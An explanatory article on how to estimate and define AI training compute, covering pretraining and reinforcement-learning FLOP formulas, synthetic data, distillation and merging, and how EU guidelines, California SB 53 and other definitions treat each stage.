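# Counting post-training, reinforcement-learning and synthetic-data compute when comparing AI models

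## What a training-compute figure counts

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Large models now take around 1e24 (10^24) or 1e25 (10^25) FLOP. Researchers use training compute to compare models that differ in most other respects, and to estimate how far one group of developers trails another. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, attaching extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP.

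Many of these comparisons set open-weight models against closed ones. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, while people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. For both kinds, the commonly cited figure mostly covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, although several other kinds of computation go into a finished model.

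### The stages of training

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient model to follow through those stages because its developers published the data, chips and time that went into them. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's training into base-model training followed by post-training, which means all training after pretraining.

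Training starts from weights that hold no knowledge. In pretraining, the model goes through a very large collection of text, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Olmo's pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, more selective dataset. Olmo's contained 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, many of them from long documents, extended the model's context (the amount of text it can handle at once) to about 65,000 tokens. Because the training objective does not change, Ettinger and colleagues count both steps as pretraining when they report costs.

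Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, here with long reasoning traces. In preference training, which comes next, the developers supply pairs of answers, one better than the other, and a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifts the model towards the better one. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is one complete answer, or one complete sequence of actions if the model is using tools.

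| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Data or method | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 chips for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Mid-training | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens | 512 chips per run, about 1.5 days with evaluation |
| Context extension | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 chips, about 1 day with evaluation |
| SFT | four runs at different learning rates | 256 chips per run, 36 hours |
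| Preference training | DPO, also at several learning rates | 64 chips per run, about 18 hours |
| RL, Olmo 3 Think | scored rollouts | about 5 days |
| RL, added for Olmo 3.1 Think | the same run, continued | 224 chips for 21 days |

Other developers order these stages differently or drop some. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a newer open model from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the largest version of which has no preference stage. The team trained five separate copies by RL, each in one domain such as search or tool use, merged their weights into a single model, and put SFT last. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports distilling more than ten specialised teacher models into the main model, which means training it to match their outputs. An outsider who assumes one standard sequence will miss some of this work.

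Synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written or rewritten, can enter at any stage. In Olmo 3, it includes the reasoning traces for SFT. In K2-Horizon, it extends to pretraining, for which the team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Training on a synthetic token takes the same compute as training on a human-written one. The usual pretraining figure includes that compute, but not the compute used to generate the synthetic token.

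Experiments use compute both before and during the main run. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion one. The four SFT runs in the table were also an experiment, meant to find a good learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. The K2 Team chose learning rates and the mix of training text through small trial runs. While pretraining its largest model, it went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the error. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or some 140 billion tokens, which are not included in the 15.1 trillion that the team reports for the finished model.

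### Two ways to calculate it

The standard estimate of pretraining compute needs only two inputs:

**pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early and influential version of the estimate that training takes 6 operations per weight per token. The forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, takes 2 operations because the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how the prediction error depends on each part of the network, takes 4 because it computes two results. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, sets out the steps for a single layer. One set of multiplications finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer uses in its own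 backward calculation. Another finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which is used to update them. Each takes 2 operations per weight.

For a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 32e9 × 15e12 ≈ 2.9e24 FLOP.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into parallel blocks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the weights that process one token. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 376 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, of which 23.6 billion are active. With the active count, its 15.1 trillion tokens give 2.1e24 FLOP. Using the total by mistake would give 3.4e25, which is sixteen times too high and well over the European threshold.

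The formula also omits some arithmetic, chiefly in attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention work per token grows with context length. Kaplan and colleagues judged it a small fraction of the total as long as the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network) is well above one twelfth of the context length. K2-Horizon meets this condition in pretraining, where its width is 6,144 and one twelfth of the context length is about 680. But its last two mid-training stages use contexts of 512,000 tokens, one twelfth of which is over 40,000, so the formula can substantially underestimate their compute. Those stages cover only about 0.3 trillion tokens, which limits the error in the total.

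The second method starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves. Utilisation falls below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Peak speed also depends on the number format, so the figure used has to match the format of the job. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra largely in a 4-bit format, in which its recent chips run several times faster than in the more common 16-bit formats.

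Olmo 3 can be used to check one method against the other. Its pretraining took about 977,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100, which has a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and Ettinger and colleagues report 41 percent utilisation. Multiplying these figures gives 1.4e24 FLOP. The formula, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, gives 1.06e24. Most of the gap comes from time lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble. The 41 percent describes training at its normal speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, at which the whole job would have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The remaining difference is about 8 percent, and attention probably accounts for much of it. An analyst who has only the dates of a run and the size of the cluster should therefore assume a lower utilisation than the one a developer quotes for smooth running.

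Utilisation can also be far below the typical range. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a smaller open model, applies the chip-hours method to each stage and arrives at 5.7e22 FLOP from roughly 250,000 hours on NVIDIA's older A100 chips. That is about a fifth of the A100's 16-bit peak, so an outsider who assumed 40 percent would have estimated about twice as much compute. Post-training ran at especially low utilisation, which the developers attribute to small batches, frequent synchronisation and generating text one token at a time. The chip-hours method is still useful for the later stages because it applies to any job on any chips, while the factor of 6 assumes that the model only trains on its tokens, and in RL the model also has to generate them.

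### How pretraining came to stand for the whole

Training-compute figures often leave out post-training, partly because pretraining compute is easier to calculate. Developers who publish training details tend to give parameter and token counts. The abstract of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pretraining tokens, and multiplying their product by six, the usual estimate of FLOP per parameter per token, gives 6.6e24 FLOP. The abstract also lists the SFT, RL and distillation that followed, but without quantities. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating compute from hardware, since the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Its database also records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from training compute.

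For several years, leaving out post-training compute changed the total very little. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, which applied SFT and RL to GPT-3. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (each equal to 8.64e19 FLOP) and RL took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, so the two later stages together added less than 2 percent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives post-training an even smaller share, with 5,000 chip-hours against 2,664,000 for pretraining and 119,000 for context extension. Those figures exclude earlier research and ablations, which are runs that test the effect of one change. An omission of 2 percent is small compared with the error Epoch AI allows for even in the compute estimates it labels "confident", which is a factor of three in either direction.

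Reasoning models increased post-training's share of training compute. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, dates this change to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which showed that training a model to produce longer reasoning could raise its scores in mathematics and coding. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and that reasoning systems also need more computation in training. RL requires a great many rollouts, and longer reasoning makes each one longer.

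As a result, two models with equal published figures may have used very different amounts of compute in total. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B share a base model, so the formula gives 1.06e24 FLOP for both. The second then had 21 more days of RL on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours, which is 12 percent of the chip-hours used for pretraining. The developers published that difference. Suppose that two other developers each pretrain a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publish nothing about later stages. One uses a further 2 percent of the pretraining compute on those stages, and the other uses as much as it did on pretraining. A model's omitted-compute ratio, r, is its compute outside pretraining divided by its pretraining compute. Here r is 0.02 for the first model and 1 for the second, though its value depends on which computation is included. A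 comparison would list both models at 2.9e24 FLOP, even though the second used nearly twice as much compute in total as the first.

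## Choosing which computation to include

An analyst can choose among five useful totals, each of which contains the one above it.

| Total | What it covers | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token training, with mid-training and context extension | How do models compare when only parameter and token counts are public? |
| Final run | Pretraining plus the post-training of the released model, including its RL rollouts | How much training did this model receive? |
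| Production | The final run plus synthetic data generation and helper models | What would a copier with the full recipe pay? |
| Development | Production plus experiments, failed runs and tuning | What did it take to arrive at this model? |
| Company research | All of a developer's research computation over a period | What could this developer afford? |

Helper models are models that a developer uses to make another model. They include teachers whose outputs the new model imitates, reward models that score its answers, and models that write its training data. The production total always includes the compute used to run a helper, but it includes the compute used to train one only if the developer trained it to help make the new model, since someone reproducing the new model could rent a general-purpose model instead of building one.

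The value of r can vary widely depending on which computation is counted. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute, post-training 20, synthetic data and helper models 30, and experiments and failed runs 150. Then r is 0.2 for the final run, 0.5 for production, which adds synthetic data and helper models, and 2 for development, which also adds experiments and failed runs. Two analysts could therefore correctly publish 0.2 and 2 for the same model. The company total can't be used to calculate a useful r for a single model because it covers work on many models.

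Someone copying a model from a published recipe can skip the experiments, because the recipe already includes their results. If the developer has also published the synthetic data, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, the copier needs compute only for the final run. Estimating how much compute a company has available requires a much wider total. A company that pretrains a model with 3e24 FLOP may have enough chips for ten times that and use the rest for research, so its largest published run is a poor guide to its total compute.

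Pretraining compute alone used to predict capability well. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI put pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute at the time the EU drafted its AI Act. Post-training has weakened the relationship. The final run and the production total both include more of the compute that now produces capability, but according to the article, how each part contributes is poorly understood, so there is no firm basis for preferring one over the other as a predictor.

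A law that sets a compute limit needs a total that picks out the right models and that developers can work out in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use such limits to find models that warrant further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments. A rough total is good enough for this purpose, as long as developers can't easily evade the limit. A narrow total makes evasion easier, because a developer could move computation from training into data generation and stay under the limit. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that any definition creates an incentive of this kind, in a study also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre while the Commission was working out its own rules.

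### What the written definitions include

Four documents define training compute in enough detail to compare. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute towards the AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has a threshold of 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives an industry association's recommendations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* documents the convention Epoch uses for its database.

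| Does it count? | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Yes | Yes, by name | No specific rule | Yes, possibly in the fine-tuning column |
| Synthetic data generation | Yes, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Discarded outputs | Yes, for private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Experiments | No | Not mentioned | No, for discarded versions | Not mentioned |
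| Training of teachers and reward models | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

RL causes the least disagreement. The Californian total covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Commission includes RL under a general rule that developers should account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The Forum has no rule for RL, although it treats post-trained variants as models that a developer may have to report.

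Epoch AI's documentation defines training compute as a total that includes pretraining and any pretrained base model used as a component. Fine-tuning goes in a separate column if the developers describe it as fine-tuning, or if a distinct phase of training clearly starts from a pretrained model. RL on a finished base model seems to fit that description. In the 2025 article, however, Epoch AI describes its estimates as an unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute, excluding synthetic data generation. Anyone who takes a figure from the database therefore has to check whether that entry includes post-training.

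The Commission goes furthest on synthetic data because the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Its guidelines include the forward passes that generated the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission exempts public data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out all reusable synthetic data, arguing that it resembles human-written data and that auditors would struggle to find it in a dataset. They acknowledged that the Act's wording suggests including it.

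The exemption for public data matters when comparing open-weight with closed models. Suppose two developers each use 5e23 FLOP to generate training text, and only one publishes its text. The Commission's rule adds that compute only to the total of the developer that kept its text private. An analyst comparing effort should count it for both.

Experiments don't count toward the legal totals. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn, such as compute used for exploratory research or a failed attempt to generate data. The Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. SB 53 has no provision that would include experiments. A developer could therefore use more compute on finding a training recipe than on carrying it out, and correctly report only the compute used to carry it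 out to both authorities.

The guidelines also exclude the training of reward models and teachers, as well as evaluations and safety testing. They do not exclude running a reward model or a teacher during training, so that computation should count under the general rule. Leaving out the teacher's training can make a large difference for distilled models. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and used about 3 percent as much training compute. A total that covers only the student makes DistilBERT look about thirty times more efficient than BERT, even though much of what it learned came from BERT's training.

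By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider how simply a developer can apply the definition and whether outsiders can verify the result. Both criteria favour counting little beyond the final training run, since outsiders can rarely see how much data a developer generated or how many helper models it trained.

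### Rollouts that never reach an update

In RL, developers often discard rollouts after using compute to generate them. An answer may be too long, for example, or a problem may be so easy that every attempt succeeds and the model has nothing to learn from it.

A definition that counts only parameter updates would miss nearly all the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained through self-play. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP and that training on the move took about 1e11, or about 0.2 percent of the total. They propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Self-play and RL rollouts both meet the second condition.

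It is less clear whether discarded rollouts count under that test, because the study's annex also lets developers leave out outputs that never feed into an update. The Commission's guidelines, however, count discarded synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, since the developer could not have selected the 10 without producing the rest. The guidelines do not cover rollouts separately, but the same reasoning applies to them.

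Any comparison of resources should count discarded rollouts as part of the final run, because anyone reproducing the model would have to generate them too. The chip-hours method includes them automatically, but an estimate based on the tokens the model trained on leaves them out.

### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, rather than putting either model through a single RL stage before release. Each specialist began with SFT on data from its own area, then went through RL with group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The developers also trained distinct specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties on answer length.

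DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student, which is the model intended for release, writes its own rollouts. The specialists act as teachers, processing the same text and giving a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher relevant to the task. More than ten teachers contributed to one student, and this step entirely replaced the mixed RL stage that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

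The student's rollouts, the teachers' passes over them and the student's updates are all part of making the released model. It is less clear whether to count the SFT and RL that produced the teachers. The Commission's guidelines exclude the training of parent models in distillation, even where the parent and the student count as the same model, so the European total leaves out the teachers' RL. SB 53 can be read either way. DeepSeek did apply RL to a preceding foundation model, which suggests including it, but the weights that RL produced are not the ones DeepSeek released.

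The European rule looks arbitrary when applied to K2-Horizon, whose developers merged their five RL specialists instead of distilling them. The guidelines include the compute behind all merged weights, so K2-Horizon's specialist RL counts in full. Two developers could train identical specialists with the same compute and report different totals because one distilled them and the other merged them. Erben and colleagues proposed much the same split. They would count only the compute for running frozen teachers in distillation, but include each specialist's own compute in merging.

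For the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the choice could decide its legal status. It has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens, which gives 6 × 49e9 × 33e12 ≈ 9.7e24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Other counted computation equal to 3.1 percent of pretraining would put it over. If, for illustration, DeepSeek trained ten specialists and each used 2 percent of the pretraining compute, including them would raise the total to about 1.16e25. Under the guidelines, these specialists would add nothing, and whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on distillation, synthetic data and the attention operations that the formula omits. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, a margin about ten times the distance between 9.7e24 and the threshold.

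The production total includes specialists whether a developer merges or distils them, but it should count their shared base model only once. Adding up the full training of ten specialists would count DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining ten times, giving a figure near 1e26.

### Base models with several descendants or another owner

The same risk of double counting arises when a developer releases several models from one base, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think. Each model's total should include the full shared pretraining run, because both models depend on it. But adding the two totals would overstate the compute the Allen Institute used by about 977,000 chip-hours. An estimate of a developer's total compute should therefore count each base once and add the later stages of every release.

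Regulators must also decide whether each release is a new model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does after a large pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Later rounds of RL therefore add to the same total and can push a model over the threshold after its release. The guidelines are less clear on whether the compute of two parallel branches from one base model should be added together. The Frontier Model Forum would have developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. This would reduce paperwork but leave gaps in any public record of post-training compute.

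When one developer builds on another's base model, the right total depends on whether it is meant to measure the model's capability or what the developer could afford. The Allen Institute's Tülu 405B starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Erben and colleagues estimate that its preference training took about 5e20 FLOP, compared with 4e25 for the base. Epoch AI's convention would include the base, which makes sense for measuring capability because nearly everything the model can do depends on Meta's pretraining. But 4e25 would be far too high as a measure of what the Allen Institute could afford. A comparison between developers should use only the compute that each one paid for.

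European rules separate the two matters based on how much compute the second company added. It takes on the duties of a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 1e25 FLOP for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 1e23 for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying a model whose training compute is undisclosed may therefore face a limit that depends on the model's classification and is a hundred times lower for models outside the systemic-risk class. In California, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. That wording seems to exclude a company that only lightly tunes someone else's model.

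The choice matters even more when a developer combines several pretrained models. Erben and colleagues considered a mixture-of-experts model made from ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP. They recommended counting only the largest component, 1e25 FLOP, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. The Commission's rule on existing weights suggests counting the sum, 1e26 FLOP. The sum is correct for someone who would have to train all ten models to reproduce the combined one.

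### Adding pretraining FLOP to RL FLOP

Every total wider than pretraining adds together operations that do different things. Epoch AI sets out the case against such totals in its article on compute-based policies. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, o1 scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have barely changed the results. If so, a FLOP of RL added far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, but a plain sum counts them equally. A developer could stay well below a legal threshold and still produce a model more capable than those the threshold was meant to cover.

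The size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and Epoch AI presents both that link and the compute figure as its best guesses. Part of o1's advantage also comes from longer reasoning during use, which training compute totals don't include. The evidence is firmer for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during 8,000 steps of RL. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model.

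These results are a good reason not to treat total compute as a measure of capability, but they do not provide a better way to add RL and pretraining compute. A weighted sum would need a conversion rate between the two, which would differ from model to model because the base model and the reward signal limit how well RL works. Pretraining compute has a similar problem, because better data and algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less of it than a few years ago. Analysts still add and compare pretraining FLOP from different years, even though the same amount produces different capability.

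Pretraining and RL compute can be added together because the total measures resources. Both use the same chips, and a developer that uses its cluster for a month on one cannot use that month on the other. The article grants that compute is roughly known before training, open to audit afterwards and comparable between organisations. Compute can therefore help identify which models deserve a closer look without predicting how capable they are. Epoch AI's own estimates use the unweighted sum.

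FLOP are an imperfect measure even of resources. The Commission, the Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its number format, although operations in shorter formats take less chip time. A job at 10 percent utilisation also occupies the same chips four times as long as a job with the same FLOP at 40 percent, and RL tends to have lower utilisation. Chip-hours on a stated type of chip are therefore the better unit for questions of cost. Whichever unit they use, analysts should publish the pretraining, RL and data-generation figures beside their sum, so that readers who think an RL FLOP is worth more can apply their own weight.

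## Calculating the compute of a reinforcement-learning run

During RL, a model generates text as well as training on it, so an estimate has to add up the compute for several jobs, each with its own amount per token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for V4's specialists, is a good method to start with because it is widely used and has few parts.

### One step of GRPO

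A GRPO step starts with a batch of prompts, such as 256 math problems. The current model generates several responses to each prompt, called rollouts, choosing tokens partly at random so the rollouts differ. A program then scores each rollout, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Next, the algorithm compares each rollout's score with the average for its group, which is all the rollouts for the same prompt. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO usually also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. The updated model then generates the rollouts for the next step.

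Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken before RL. The reference model has to process every rollout so that the algorithm can work out the penalty.

As in pretraining, a forward pass takes 2 operations per weight and a backward pass takes 4. With N active parameters, the costs are:

| Part of the step | Computation | FLOP per rollout token |
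|---|---|---|
| Generation | One forward pass | 2N |
| Reference model (optional) | One forward pass by the frozen copy | 2N |
| Update | One forward and one backward pass | 6N |
| Total | | 8N, or 10N with a reference model |

Scoring takes almost no compute when a program only has to check an answer. The update includes a second forward pass over text the model has already produced. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that an inference engine generates each rollout and a separate training engine processes it again. The second pass is needed because the backward pass uses intermediate values that inference software normally discards. If a developer mixes in worked answers from another source, training on those takes only 6N FLOP per token, because the model doesn't generate them.

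Two papers use the two totals in the table. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count 10N for small models that they trained on chess puzzles. Their version of GRPO includes the drift penalty, and they note that the total falls to 8N without a reference model. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, count 8N for a model trained on logic puzzles. Their main method learns from the successful rollouts, giving more weight to successes on harder prompts, and has no drift penalty. The papers use the same arithmetic, so their totals differ only because their algorithms do. Reducing the penalty's weight doesn't reduce the compute it requires. Shen and colleagues set the weight to only 0.001, but the reference model still has to process everything.

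The GRPO update compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. Inference software can record the earlier probability, but some developers recalculate it in the training engine for accuracy. This extra pass adds 2N, bringing the total to 12N with a reference model.

### The formula and an example

Multiplying the cost per token by the number of tokens gives the whole run:

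**RL compute ≈ prompts × rollouts per prompt × mean length × cost per token**

The number of prompts includes repeats, so a problem that the model attempts in three steps counts three times. The length includes the prompt and the response. Song and colleagues count prompt tokens even though their update ignores errors on them, because the model still has to process them.

The earlier hypothetical model has 32 billion active parameters and used 2.9e24 FLOP to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens. If its developer runs RL on 500,000 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 20,000 tokens per rollout, the run generates 8 million rollouts and 1.6e11 tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, or 3.2e11, the run takes about 5.1e22 FLOP, which is 1.8 percent of pretraining compute. At 8N, it takes 4.1e22 FLOP, or 1.4 percent.

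If the same model does both, N appears in the RL estimate and the pretraining estimate and cancels out of their ratio:

**RL compute ÷ pretraining compute ≈ (10 ÷ 6) × (rollout tokens ÷ pretraining tokens)**

An analyst can therefore estimate RL's contribution to r without knowing the model's size, which is useful for closed models. The ratio also shows how much RL would match pretraining compute. At 10N, the two are equal when RL uses 0.6 rollout tokens for every pretraining token, or 9 trillion in this example. At 8N, they are equal at about 11 trillion.

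Nine trillion tokens is 56 times the example's count, but moderate increases in each factor can produce it because the factors multiply. A run with 5 million prompts, 32 rollouts per prompt and 60,000 tokens per rollout would generate 9.6 trillion tokens in 160 million rollouts. Developers already work at a similar scale, at least in the number of rollouts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters whose post-training generated more than 100 million rollouts.

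### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer trains once on every rollout and uses no other large model. Real runs usually differ in ways that add compute.

Discarded rollouts are the most common addition. Many developers drop any group whose rollouts all get the same score, since every difference from the average is then zero. Reflection AI also discarded rollouts that missed a deadline, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished. When a chip failed during generation, the system started the affected rollouts again from the prompt. The calculation should therefore use separate token counts for generation and training, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does:

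**RL compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on**

A reference model adds 2N FLOP for each token it processes. If the developer makes several update passes over the same batch, the second term counts the tokens once per pass.

Older actor-critic methods also train a second model, the critic, to predict the eventual reward while the main model learns to act (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a critic. A critic as large as the main model takes about 2N FLOPs per token to make predictions and 6N to train, which nearly doubles the total. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts compute separately for the main model, reference model, reward model and critic, since they can differ in size.

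A judge, which is a model that scores rollouts or checks them for cheating, uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it processes or generates. This compute can be small. In Reflection AI's coding tasks, for example, a judge was given only the final code change from rollouts that had passed their automated tests. But a judge that had ten times as many active parameters as the main model and processed every rollout in full would add 20N FLOP per token, tripling the example's total.

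Attention also matters more in RL than in most pretraining because rollouts can be very long. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives the extra compute per token of a forward pass as 4 × layers × heads × head size × sequence length. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and its heads have a combined size of 5,120. A token halfway through a 20,000-token rollout attends to the 10,000 tokens before it, which takes about 1.3e10 FLOP, compared with 6.4e10 for the weights. Attention therefore adds about 20 percent on average. In a 256,000-token rollout, attention would take 2.6 times as much compute as the weights. Many recent models restrict or compress attention to reduce this compute, so an analyst needs to know the model's design before applying the correction.

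The table applies four of these additions to the example, one at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per trained token | Total FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10N | 5.1e22 | 1.8% |
| One discarded rollout for each one used | 12N | 6.1e22 | 2.1% |
| A second update pass on every batch | 16N | 8.2e22 | 2.8% |
| A critic of the same size | 18N | 9.2e22 | 3.2% |
| Attention in 20,000-token rollouts | about 12N | 6.2e22 | 2.1% |

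With all four together, and the critic also making two update passes, the run takes about 2e23 FLOP, or 7 percent of pretraining. These corrections can nearly quadruple an estimate, but a run of this size would need many more rollout tokens or a very large judge to rival pretraining.

Tasks with tools need a further correction, because an estimate based only on the text the model generates would miss the compute used to process input. An agent that runs commands and reads the results has to take in new text at every turn. The system caches earlier calculations so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time. In Reflection AI's run, the cache covered more than 94 percent of input tokens. Even so, for much of the run the model processed more uncached input than it generated, partly because each change to the weights made the system recalculate the earlier conversation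 at the next turn.

An agent's commands run in sandboxes, isolated environments where it can edit files and run tests. Reflection AI spread its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. Running a test suite takes processor time and costs money, but hardly any of that processing is the arithmetic counted in training FLOP. An estimate of training compute can therefore leave it out, although an estimate of cost should include it.

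Song and colleagues list several smaller omissions from their 8N estimate, including evaluation, padding and work lost in restarts. They also leave out activation recomputation, in which the training engine saves memory by discarding intermediate values and calculating them again during the backward pass. Reflection AI recomputed all of these values in its long-context RL, which adds roughly another forward pass, or 2N. Developers usually exclude recomputation when they report utilisation, so an analyst who adds it to one side of a comparison should add it to the other.

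### Why generation uses chips poorly

RL takes a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP, mainly because chips are inefficient at generating text. To produce one token of one rollout, a chip reads every active weight from memory and performs two operations with it. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip performs one operation for each byte it reads. NVIDIA's H200 can perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, according to figures in a comment on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*. An H200 working on one rollout at a time would therefore use about 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity.

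Generating many rollouts at once helps because the chip can read the weights once per step for all of them. In a simple model, about 200 rollouts at a time would be enough for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights. Mixture-of-experts models need far more because each expert handles only a fraction of the tokens. The comment suggests a fraction of 1/8 to 1/32, which would raise the requirement to thousands of rollouts. Each rollout also needs its own cache, and long rollouts leave less memory for others. Training avoids the problem because the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens together.

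Chip utilization falls further near the end of a batch, when only the longest rollouts are still running and fewer of them share each reading of the weights. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured a 7-billion-parameter model that finished 99 percent of its rollouts within 30 seconds but took 88 seconds to finish them all. In an experiment in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), throughput fell from 13.71 trillion FLOP per second per chip early in generation to 0.11 trillion near the end. Even the higher figure is under 2 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak.

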